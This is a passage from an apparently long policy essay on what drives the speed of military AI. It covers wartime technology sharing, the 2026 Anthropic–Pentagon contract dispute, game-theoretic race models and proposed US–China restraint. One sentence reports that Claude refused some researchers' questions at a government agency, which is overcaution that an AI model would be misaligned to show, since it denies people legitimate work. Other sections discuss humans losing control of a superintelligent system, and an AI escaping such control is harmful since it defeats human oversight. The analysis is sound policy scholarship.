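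That arrangement ended soon after the war. In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, which made communicating restricted nuclear data punishable by death, with no exception for Britain. In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb alone. "We could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly of this new development," said the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin. Britain tested its bomb on 3 October 1952, more than five and a half years after the decision, whereas the Manhattan Project had taken about three years. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* explains that Britain had no test site at home and relied on an ally for one, the Monte Bello Islands off Australia. A month after the British test, the United States exploded its first hydrogen device.

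The cut-off probably delayed Britain's bomb, but it is hard to say by how much. Britain was close to bankruptcy and would have moved slowly even with American help. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, three years before Britain, partly because Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team, had passed it secrets from the Manhattan Project. The cut-off also gave Britain a reason to start its own programme, so withholding research from an ally can sometimes increase the ally's effort.

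### Did a common enemy do the work?

Sceptics can reply that a common enemy explains both cases. Britain gave away its secrets in 1940 because it feared invasion. Nuclear sharing lapsed after the defeat of Germany and Japan, and it resumed in full only in 1958, after Sputnik alarmed Washington. On this reading, alliances are just one way that rivalry speeds up research.

This mostly explains why allies share, but not how much the Americans gained. The United States was neutral in 1940, and according to MIT News, the Radiation Laboratory started work fourteen months before the country entered the war. Germany was already fighting, and one of its companies had experimented with 10-centimetre radar by 1935. But the Germans had nothing as good as the British magnetron until they recovered one from a bomber shot down near Rotterdam in 1943.

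A common enemy is not always enough to make allies share. When the Soviet Union tested its bomb in 1949, Britain pressed the United States for full nuclear collaboration. Any chance of that ended a few months later, when Fuchs was exposed as a Soviet spy and fear of further spies made Washington more secretive towards Britain too. The Americans also thought they had little to gain, and one congressman compared swapping nuclear knowledge with Britain to "trading a horse for a rabbit". By 1958 Britain had tested its own hydrogen bombs and had more to offer. Allies seem to share most when they fear the same enemy and each has something the other lacks, so it matters which ally holds which input.

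### Magnetrons and models

An ally could copy an AI model's weights, the numbers that training produces, within hours, whereas Bell took about six weeks to copy the magnetron. But the companies with the strongest models usually sell access and keep the weights. A government can cut off that access overnight, which Britain could not have done with the magnetron.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, including Americans, and allied governments were "spooked", according to CEPA, a transatlantic think tank. The department lifted the controls on 30 June but can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Around the same time,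 the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure AI supply chains, so the United States was seeking inputs from its allies while restricting their access to American models.

These were commercial models, and an allied army might negotiate better terms. It could also download an open-weight model, which nobody can switch off. But many popular open-weight models are Chinese, and few NATO armies would want to rely on them. Lawfare puts Chinese models at about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models.

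Combat data are harder to share than AI models or the magnetron. The Tizard Mission could hand over the magnetron once, but combat footage goes out of date as the enemy changes its camouflage and jamming, so a partner has to keep sending more. Video can also reveal where units were and what their sensors can detect, so its owner has reason to withhold some. Software trained on one army's cameras may also do worse on another's.

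When Bell's engineers X-rayed the sample magnetron, they found eight cavities where the drawings showed six, and they had to ask the laboratory at Wembley which was right. The laboratory had tried several versions and sent one that did not match the drawings. Allies who share footage will also need people on call who know which camera recorded it, from what height, and how someone decided that a blurred shape was a tank.

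## The case that companies and domestic institutions set the pace

Physicists working for a government at war developed the cavity magnetron, whereas the Claude family of AI models came from Anthropic, a company that makes most of its money from civilian customers. In June 2026, the US government cut off foreigners' access to the newest Claude models for 18 days.

Some analysts conclude from cases like Claude's that companies and domestic institutions affect the speed of military AI more than rivals or allies do. In their view, companies develop the best models for commercial markets, and the methods behind them soon spread to other countries, so the major powers all have similar technology. Armed forces then differ mainly in how well they can adopt it, which depends on domestic factors such as contract law, security rules, military careers and politics.

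### Company money and military money

Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that four American technology companies plan a combined $720 to $740 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for AI data centres. The table shows this total beside the Pentagon's figures.

| Spending | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Amazon, 2026 | 220 |
| Google, 2026 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | 170 |
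| Meta, 2026 | 135–145 |
| Pentagon, AI and autonomy, fiscal 2026 | 13.4 |
| Pentagon, AI computing, requested for fiscal 2027 | 46.0 |

The companies plan to spend more than 50 times the Pentagon's budget for AI and autonomy. In the third quarter they spent $210 billion, or about $13.4 billion every six days.

This is a rough comparison between the companies' capital spending and the Pentagon's $13.4 billion request for AI and autonomy. It may overstate the gap, because capital spending also pays for things like Amazon's warehouses and the Pentagon keeps some of its AI spending secret. On the other hand, most of the $13.4 billion is for vehicles, including $1.7 billion for maritime ones, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). If only half of the companies' capital spending went to AI, that would still be about 27 times the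 Pentagon's request.

The Pentagon's plans to build more of its own computing depend on Congress. They include $4.2 billion for "Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure", a programme with no earlier funding. All of that money would come through reconciliation, according to Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military's own AI infrastructure*, so Congress may never approve it.

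These figures are good evidence that companies set the pace of general AI research, but weaker evidence about specialised military work, because a company with civilian customers has little reason to train software to spot a tank under camouflage. More than 200 Ukrainian companies help to make AI-powered drones, according to *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026), a paper from the Austrian Institute for International Affairs (oiip). But their main customer is an army, and the war determines what it needs.

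### Idea fluidity

Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain and research scientist, writes for West Point's Modern War Institute that a lead in AI research is hard to keep because the main methods behind AI spread quickly across borders through published papers, open models and researchers who change countries. He calls this "idea fluidity."

He contrasts AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of fission has been in textbooks for nearly a century, yet only nine states have ever built a nuclear weapon, because enriched uranium is scarce and governments can intercept it. AI needs scarce resources too, mainly computing power and skilled people, but companies sell the chips around the world and the supply is growing. AI laboratories also publish far more detail about their methods than bomb designers did.

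Dotterrer estimates that open-weight models match the best commercial ones after about three months, and that people can run models of that quality on consumer hardware within a year. When Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside programmers modified it within weeks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which combined techniques from Western research and rivalled the best American models although DeepSeek had fewer advanced chips. Other Chinese laboratories built on R1 within months.

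His evidence is stronger for papers and open models than for people. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Researchers also moved between countries less than before. Nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities. Chinese researchers can apparently learn from Western work without leaving home.

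Companies can also copy a model that its owner keeps closed. In "distillation", engineers train a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that Chinese laboratories use this method to keep up with American ones. Späth calls the steady catching-up a "rubber-band dynamic" and thinks its future depends on how well the leading companies can protect their models.

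Some companies already withhold their best models from general sale. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to only about 50 partners. A three-month lag behind the models on sale may therefore be a longer lag behind the best ones that exist. In cyber operations even three months could matter a great deal, because a flaw is useful to an attacker only until someone fixes it. The same delay matters much less for a targeting system that takes years to reach military units.

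### The adoption argument

Paul Scharre, whose spending test found no arms race in AI, thinks the United States and China are instead in an "adoption competition". In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in October 2025, he guessed that the leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. He put the US military five years behind the frontier on a charitable estimate, and perhaps ten. If he is right, a one-year lead in the laboratory is worth very little, and a military would gain far more by cutting its delay from ten years to five. He added that with tanks and aircraft, working out how to use them mattered more than having them first.

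Scharre's estimate is a guess about a very large organisation, and the delay clearly varies within it. The Pentagon opened its GenAI.mil portal in December 2025, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Pentagon staff can now use fairly recent models to draft a memo, while the software inside a ship or missile may be much older.

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a broader version of the argument in his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, which studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. He argues that the countries that gained most were those that spread these technologies widely, which takes many ordinary engineers, and that they were often not the inventors. Germany led in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, for example, but the United States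 rose faster because its factories adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts on a large scale. Ding's book is about economic power, so applying it to armies requires assuming that armed forces absorb technology much as industries do.

Analysts who agree that adoption matters disagree about which countries are good at it. Ding has argued that China is worse at spreading technology through its economy than its research output suggests. Dotterrer cites Shannon Vaughn of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, who thinks China's policy of military-civil fusion helps it move commercial techniques quickly into military use. Both could be right, since Ding describes a whole economy and Vaughn describes a procurement system. Outsiders can read Chinese contract notices, but they rarely learn whether a unit uses what the army bought. Scharre thinks it is unclear which country has the advantage.

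Späth accepts the adoption argument only for some countries. He thinks most states can get good enough AI from others and should concentrate on managing that dependence. For the United States and China, he thinks the contest is "first-past-the-post" and the best models matter a great deal. But he does not explain how a laboratory's lead would overcome the delays that Scharre describes.

Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, in *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, analysed 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, and prefer the term "geopolitical innovation race" to "arms race". In an arms race, states act as single units, seek security and gain only at each other's expense. The strategy papers describe networks of companies, universities and ministries that want wealth and status as well as security, and that sometimes gain from cooperation. The papers rarely treat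 AI as a weapon. They are useful evidence of how governments think about AI, but those the article quotes date from 2017 to 2021, and strategy papers cannot establish who sets the pace.

### From commercial model to target list

Anthropic announced in June 2024 that it was the first company to run frontier models on classified government networks. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a Congressional Research Service brief, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic and three other AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025. By February 2026 Anthropic's model Claude was part of the Maven Smart System, and Späth reports that the two helped planners select over 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours.

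About 20 months passed between the announcement and large-scale use in combat, much less than Scharre's five to ten years. Maven probably explains much of the difference. It had existed since 2017, so it already had security approvals, connections to military data and trained users. A company without such a platform would have to obtain all of these itself.

Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI companies. They generally found the Pentagon an attractive customer but disliked its buying process. They wanted quick awards and room to change the product as they worked, whereas traditional defence contracts fix the requirements in advance. Officials now say they can choose a vendor in days, so the wait for an award may have shrunk.

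Security approval for a model sometimes takes 18 months. If open models catch up in three months, as Dotterrer estimates, then in those cases anyone could download an equally capable model 15 months before the first American unit could use the original. Under the Department of War strategy, officials are to rely more on "reciprocity", in which one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work.

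A headquarters cannot use a model to summarise intelligence reports if it cannot give the model those reports. Offices often guard their data, so Hegseth required any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI chief to justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

Testing is on Hegseth's list of "blockers", but although it can delay a system, it also shows commanders when the system is likely to be wrong. Engineers must also check that a model runs on the computers aboard a ship or aircraft, which may have no connection to a data centre.

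**Training and careers.** In one test, 20 people using Maven matched the work of a 2,000-person targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Späth. Such savings in staff need skilled users, and the Army has trouble keeping its specialists. It sends some officers to study machine learning under its AI Scholars programme, but Captain Nathaniel Fairbank found that they then do worse in promotions than other officers, because the programme takes four years and they miss the posts that lead to higher rank. In December 2025 the Army created a separate AI career track, which may help.

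### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Claude's military use nearly ended in the month of the Iranian strikes because of a dispute over contract terms. In his January strategy, Hegseth had ordered officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic wanted two exceptions. In February, its chief executive refused to allow the mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Amodei, 2026, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*).

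Amodei accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary, but thought current models were too unreliable for them. He said the Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on improving the models. He also argued that surveillance law had not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

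Common Dreams reported that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, called "all lawful purposes" a "simple, commonsense request" and said no company would dictate how the military made operational decisions. His concern is reasonable, because a commander cannot safely plan around a tool that might refuse a task during an operation. Anthropic agreed that operational decisions belong to the military, but the two sides disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out a whole category of use in advance.

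On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", and did so formally in March under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one designation, finding that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

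The courts reached different decisions because they applied different laws. The law in the California case requires a bad motive by the supplier for a designation, and the judge found none. The appeals court decided that the other law requires only a reasonable concern about the product, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude refused to answer some researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a possible operation. Anthropic later fixed the refusals, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

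In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the country competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. On 18 November the administration opposed the request. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

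The Pentagon can keep Claude off its systems. On 20 November its technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He described Anthropic's limits as much broader than Amodei had, saying they ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. That seems to conflict with Claude's work in Maven.

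It is unclear how much the dispute slowed the military. US forces kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, and by 1 May Google, xAI and six other companies had agreed to supply AI for classified systems. But some defence contractors stopped using Claude, and the Pentagon had to replace a working model. It has also shut out a leading developer while trying to field the newest models within 30 days. China did nothing to cause the dispute. Google's departure from Maven in 2018 was a similar case. Rivalry may still have contributed indirectly, since Hegseth justified the demand for unrestricted models as part of a race.

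### Whether governments steer the companies

People who think that rivalry sets the pace can reply that rivalry works through the market. Governments offer companies contracts, restrict chip exports and talk constantly of a race with China, and the companies respond. Hegseth's strategy fits this account. He wants to use the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, and he made fast delivery of new models a main criterion for choosing suppliers.

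As a customer, however, the Pentagon has little influence over the largest AI companies. Anthropic could afford to refuse because its contract was worth at most $200 million, less than half a percent of its annualised revenue, which passed $47 billion in May 2026. Governments have more power as regulators, as the Commerce Department's June order to Anthropic showed. But that order slowed the use of AI, and ordering a company to make discoveries faster is much harder.

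Talk of a race comes from companies as well as governments. Schmid and colleagues note that researchers and companies appeal to nationalism to win funding and political support. Amodei's February statement began with the need to defeat "our autocratic adversaries". He also said that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is true, rivalry does affect whom companies sell to, though this example doesn't show that it affects how fast they work.

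The companies' investment looks more like competition with one another. American cloud companies already spend about five times as much as their Chinese counterparts, by Dotterrer's figures, yet the four largest raised their combined spending plans for 2026 by at least $80 billion between January and October. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because other firms delivered capacity late. Government influence may be growing, though, as Schmid and colleagues see closer ties between the American state and industry since 2025.

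The case that rivalry influences adoption is stronger, because an army under attack can change its habits quickly. Ukraine has adopted self-guiding drones, and Späth reports that in April 2026 its army captured a Russian position using only unmanned vehicles. A more distant threat seems to have less effect on the bureaucracy. In March 2021 a national commission warned that the United States could fall behind its rivals in AI, and that May the Pentagon told its offices to catalogue their data. Almost five years later, Hegseth was still ordering them to hand over the catalogues.

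## The case that racing defeats its own purpose

The Pentagon's slowness in sharing its data is a problem only if speed is worth having. Some philosophers, economists and security scholars doubt that speed is worth having when rivals are racing each other. They argue that when one side takes less care in order to move faster, the other does the same, so both end up with more dangerous technology and much the same balance of power. They think rivals would do better to slow down together. This is the security dilemma with an added hazard, because the technology could harm both sides even if neither attacked.

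Most of this writing is about superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task. Only some of the arguments also apply to drones and targeting software.

### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

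A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the team's "enmity". A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B has a capability of 1.2. Their choices depend on what they know.

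- **Neither team knows any capability, even its own.** Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. It would also add a 10% risk of disaster in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, which cancels the gain. Both teams choose complete safety, and A wins without risk.
- **Each team knows only its own capability.** The best safety level is then half the team's capability, so A chooses 0.75 and B chooses 0.6. A wins with a 25% risk of disaster.
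- **Both teams know both capabilities.** B thinks A's victory would be as bad as a disaster, so it is willing to drop all precautions, which gives it a score of 1.2. A can afford a safety level of only 0.3 before B draws level. A wins with a 70% risk of disaster.

A wins in all three cases, so cutting corners makes the race more dangerous without changing the result. The table gives the average risk over all possible capabilities, calculated with the paper's formulas, and adds a race between five teams.

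| What the teams know | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually raises the risk. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Lower enmity always reduces the risk. In the two-team race, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 33% to 19% if teams know only their own capability, and from 42% to 23% if they know each other's too.

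Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend merging teams and building trust between them. Allies who combine their AI programmes would follow the first recommendation but would still face the rival they were worried about.

The model is highly simplified. Teams choose once and cannot react to each other, and the scoring rule means that safety always slows them down. The result that knowledge makes a race more dangerous is also sensitive to the assumption that the highest score always wins.

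### What rivals know about each other

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) changed that assumption in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*. In their version, two states compete and luck can help the weaker one. How much a lead matters depends on what they call "decisiveness". A state whose score is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time at a decisiveness of 1 and 86% at a decisiveness of 6.

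Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, because a small lead is then worth a large risk. Knowing a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Two states that learn they are far apart have less reason to compete and can be more careful, while two that learn they are close may cut safety drastically. In the model's main example, openness is safer than each state knowing only its own capability up to a decisiveness of about 6, and more dangerous above that. States that do not know even their own capability are never worse off than states that know only their own.

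They also found that both sides take less care when the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, because each side bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit.

The historical examples suggest that better information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. The United States built 40 long-range missiles by 1961, to the Soviet Union's four, because it believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". Better information would probably have slowed the Americans down. But when Sputnik revealed that the Soviets were only slightly ahead, the Americans sped up. Both cases are good evidence that beliefs about a rival affect speed, but weaker evidence about safety, since neither race led to a disaster as large as the one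 in the model.

American and Chinese companies publish enough about their models for each country to know that the other is close, while much of the military work is secret. Whether this is dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead would be. If Scharre is right about adoption, neither side has much reason to take risks for a few months' lead in research. But people who fear a race to superintelligence think a small lead could decide everything.

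### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AI that matches people at most mental tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the assumptions behind such proposals but argues that racing would still be a mistake.

Their first premise is that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, including the ability to escape nuclear retaliation. The second is that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival. Advocates of a race need both premises, because otherwise there would be no decisive advantage to win or no rival states trying to win it. Katzke and Futerman draw three conclusions from these premises.

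A race could start a war, because if an American project threatened to make Chinese or Russian nuclear weapons useless, those governments might attack its data centres or chip factories before it was finished. The United States could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but that contradicts the second premise. It could try to keep the project secret, but the size of the data centres would make that very hard. Otherwise, its rivals would hold back only if they believed they could win the race themselves, and a race that close would leave nobody time for safety. If rivals could steal the results, they would have less reason to attack, but the United States would gain little from being first.

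A race also makes it more likely that people lose control of the AI system they are building. A lead would be decisive only if the technology improved very suddenly, since rivals could otherwise catch up. Sudden improvement would leave little time to develop ways of controlling the system, and a system that could defeat every army would be extremely dangerous if it escaped control.

Finally, winning could destroy what the winner wanted to protect. The few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over Congress and the courts as over foreign armies.

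Katzke and Futerman think these dangers make the rivalry a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does too. People who favour racing usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The table shows payoffs for both games. The prisoner's dilemma payoffs come from *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025), which reconstructs the case for racing before rejecting it.

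| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 10 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the trust dilemma, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. Let *p* be that chance. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), and the two are equal when *p* is 1/9. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect. The one-in-nine figure depends on their choice of 10 as the value of mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing however likely its rival is to hold back.

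Their argument also applies only to superintelligence. They say that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, because military and civilian uses are almost impossible to tell apart and inspectors would see too many secrets. They think a superintelligence project would be easier to spot, since today's methods would require enormous data centres, although they admit that this could change if developers learned to spread the work over many sites. They do not object to the United States seeking a general technological lead, so even if they are right, it does not follow that states should slow down work on drones.

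### Competing under the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025) agree that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be a mistake. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They expect China would spot the project's secret desert compound by satellite and would not wait for the United States to finish.

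But Hendrycks and colleagues have no faith in a voluntary pause either. They point out that supporters of a pause want countries to stop when a model shows dangerous abilities, such as hacking, but armed forces want exactly those abilities. Without a way to check, each side would suspect the other of secret work and carry on.

They propose deterrence instead. Under what they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", a state that tries to gain total dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. A rival might begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building or threaten other targets. They think defence against all this is impractical. An underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal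 one, and insiders could still sabotage it.

States could make the standoff safer by spelling out in advance which actions would provoke which responses. Companies should also build data centres far from cities, and inspections could help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

Below that limit, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to compete. They recommend that states buy AI-enabled weapons, make advanced chips at home and keep those chips away from terrorists. Their strategy would slow only the most extreme kind of AI research and leave most military AI development free to speed up.

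Like Katzke and Futerman, they think that a bid for dominance invites attack, but the two groups disagree about whether shared fear can produce an agreement or only threats.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that threats to attack a rival's AI programme are credible. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a large programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear power's data centres to prevent something that looks harmless. They make an exception for a visible "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, because a government might then prefer risking war to being dominated.

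If this is right, the Manhattan Trap argument is somewhat weaker, because the danger of war is smaller. The case for the sabotage strategy weakens more, because a threat that nobody expects a state to carry out deters no one. The danger of losing control remains either way.

Rendall and colleagues also question whether a race to superintelligence exists. They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no clear public sign that China is trying to build superintelligence first. The United States has allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd for a country in an all-out race. Public behaviour is weak evidence about secret programmes, though, and Rendall and colleagues accept that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep saying that it is already racing.

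### When holding back pays

Katzke and Futerman largely assume that rivals face a trust dilemma. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when this is true. In their model, each of two states either races, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pauses to make its system safe. They base this rough risk figure on surveys of AI researchers.

A simplified version shows how the result depends on the stakes. Two states are equally capable, and one that races is sure to beat one that pauses. Victory is worth 1 and defeat 0. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 0.5. Racing against a state that pauses is worth 0.85 minus 15% of the cost of a catastrophe. Even a state that fully trusts its rival to pause will therefore race, unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as victory is good. Above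 that level, the states face a trust dilemma, because each prefers to pause if the other does but neither gains by pausing alone.

In the full model, racing is most often the only stable result when the two states are nearly level. If they fear a catastrophe more, they face a trust dilemma, and if they fear it enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. In a fourth case, the leader pauses and the weaker state races to overtake it, so a lead does not always make the race safer.

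Roussel and colleagues think there is little room for a pause now, but that the room is growing as fear of AI grows. Their evidence is mainly open letters and opinion polls, many of them American, which may not reflect what leaders in Beijing or Washington believe. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe.

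Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, let the competitors adjust their speed as they go. Two companies improve their AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading company gets further ahead of what is safe. If the risk is low, the companies always race. If it is high, the stable result is "pacing", in which the leader slows down or stops until safety catches up. In between, either result can be stable, depending on what each company expects of the other. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

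They found that pacing is harder to sustain when companies can hide their progress for a while, because a cheat can build up a lead before anyone responds. Ignorance was often safer in the earlier models, but Armstrong and colleagues describe a single choice, where learning that a rival is close can only tempt a team to cut corners. In a long competition, a state that can see its rival speed up can respond, which makes cheating less attractive. Real states are probably closer to a long competition, though being able to respond would help little if one breakthrough could decide the outcome.

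### The tests the V-22 programme skipped

Rushing military technology can do harm even without superintelligence. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* uses the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane, to show how military programmes skip tests. A rotor that descends too quickly can sink into its own downwash and lose lift, a condition called vortex ring state. The programme planned 103 tests of this condition but ran only 33 because of schedule pressure. In April 2000 a V-22 crashed after entering vortex ring state, killing 19 service members. Four crashes during development killed 30 people in all.

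Skipping the tests did not save time in the end. The Government Accountability Office concluded in *Defense Acquisitions* that the aircraft was not ready for full production, and the Pentagon postponed that step. The Marines did not have a squadron ready for operations until 2007. The auditors had found that successful programmes follow a careful sequence of development and testing and finish in much less time than others. Safety may often speed up fielding, although the race models assume that it always reduces speed.

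The V-22 is nevertheless a poor example of a race, since no foreign rival was building a similar aircraft and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline. The case shows how schedule pressure affects testing, but rivalry is only one possible source of that pressure. Rivalry could become a strong source of it in military AI, now that Hegseth has listed testing among the "blockers" to remove.

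Testing AI is also harder than testing a rotor, because engineers know which physical conditions cause vortex ring state, whereas a target-recognition model can fail on images that nobody thought to try. But in wartime, delay is also harmful. A Ukrainian unit whose drones keep losing their signal might reasonably accept a self-guiding one that sometimes misses. The same risk would be much harder to justify in peacetime for a system that could start a war by mistake.

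### Slowing down together in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about these risks. After a summit in September 2026, Washington announced a dialogue with Beijing on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said more specifically that the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included that agreement, according to Voice of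 America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026).

The incident channel could stop an accident from turning into a war, but nothing the two governments have announced limits how fast either develops AI. A rule about human involvement would affect how armies use their systems, and without a text nobody can say what counts as involvement. The agreement Katzke and Futerman want would need terms that each side could check.

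In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note that the heads of several rival companies soon supported the idea, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools a slowdown would need.

Amodei set out a plan for legislation in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Leading laboratories would have to assess the risks of their models, accept outside testing, host evaluators on their premises, and wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The government could block risky training, but Amodei opposes a general pause.

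According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), Trump adviser David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Other critics also think government intervention would mainly protect established companies. They have a point, since a large company can afford evaluators and risk assessments more easily than a new one. But the waiting period would mostly restrain the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

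Trump's objection is about China. Rendall and colleagues report that he declared in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Amodei's rules would bind American laboratories but not Chinese ones. If American companies are six to twelve months ahead, as Scharre guessed in 2025, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead, and each much stronger model would require another wait. The waits would affect the Pentagon less, because a model can already spend 18 months waiting for security approval.

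The evaluators would make it harder for American companies to hide their progress, which Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests would help with pacing. But they would report to Washington, so Beijing would see no more of the American laboratories than before.

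## Do threatened states or allied states innovate more?

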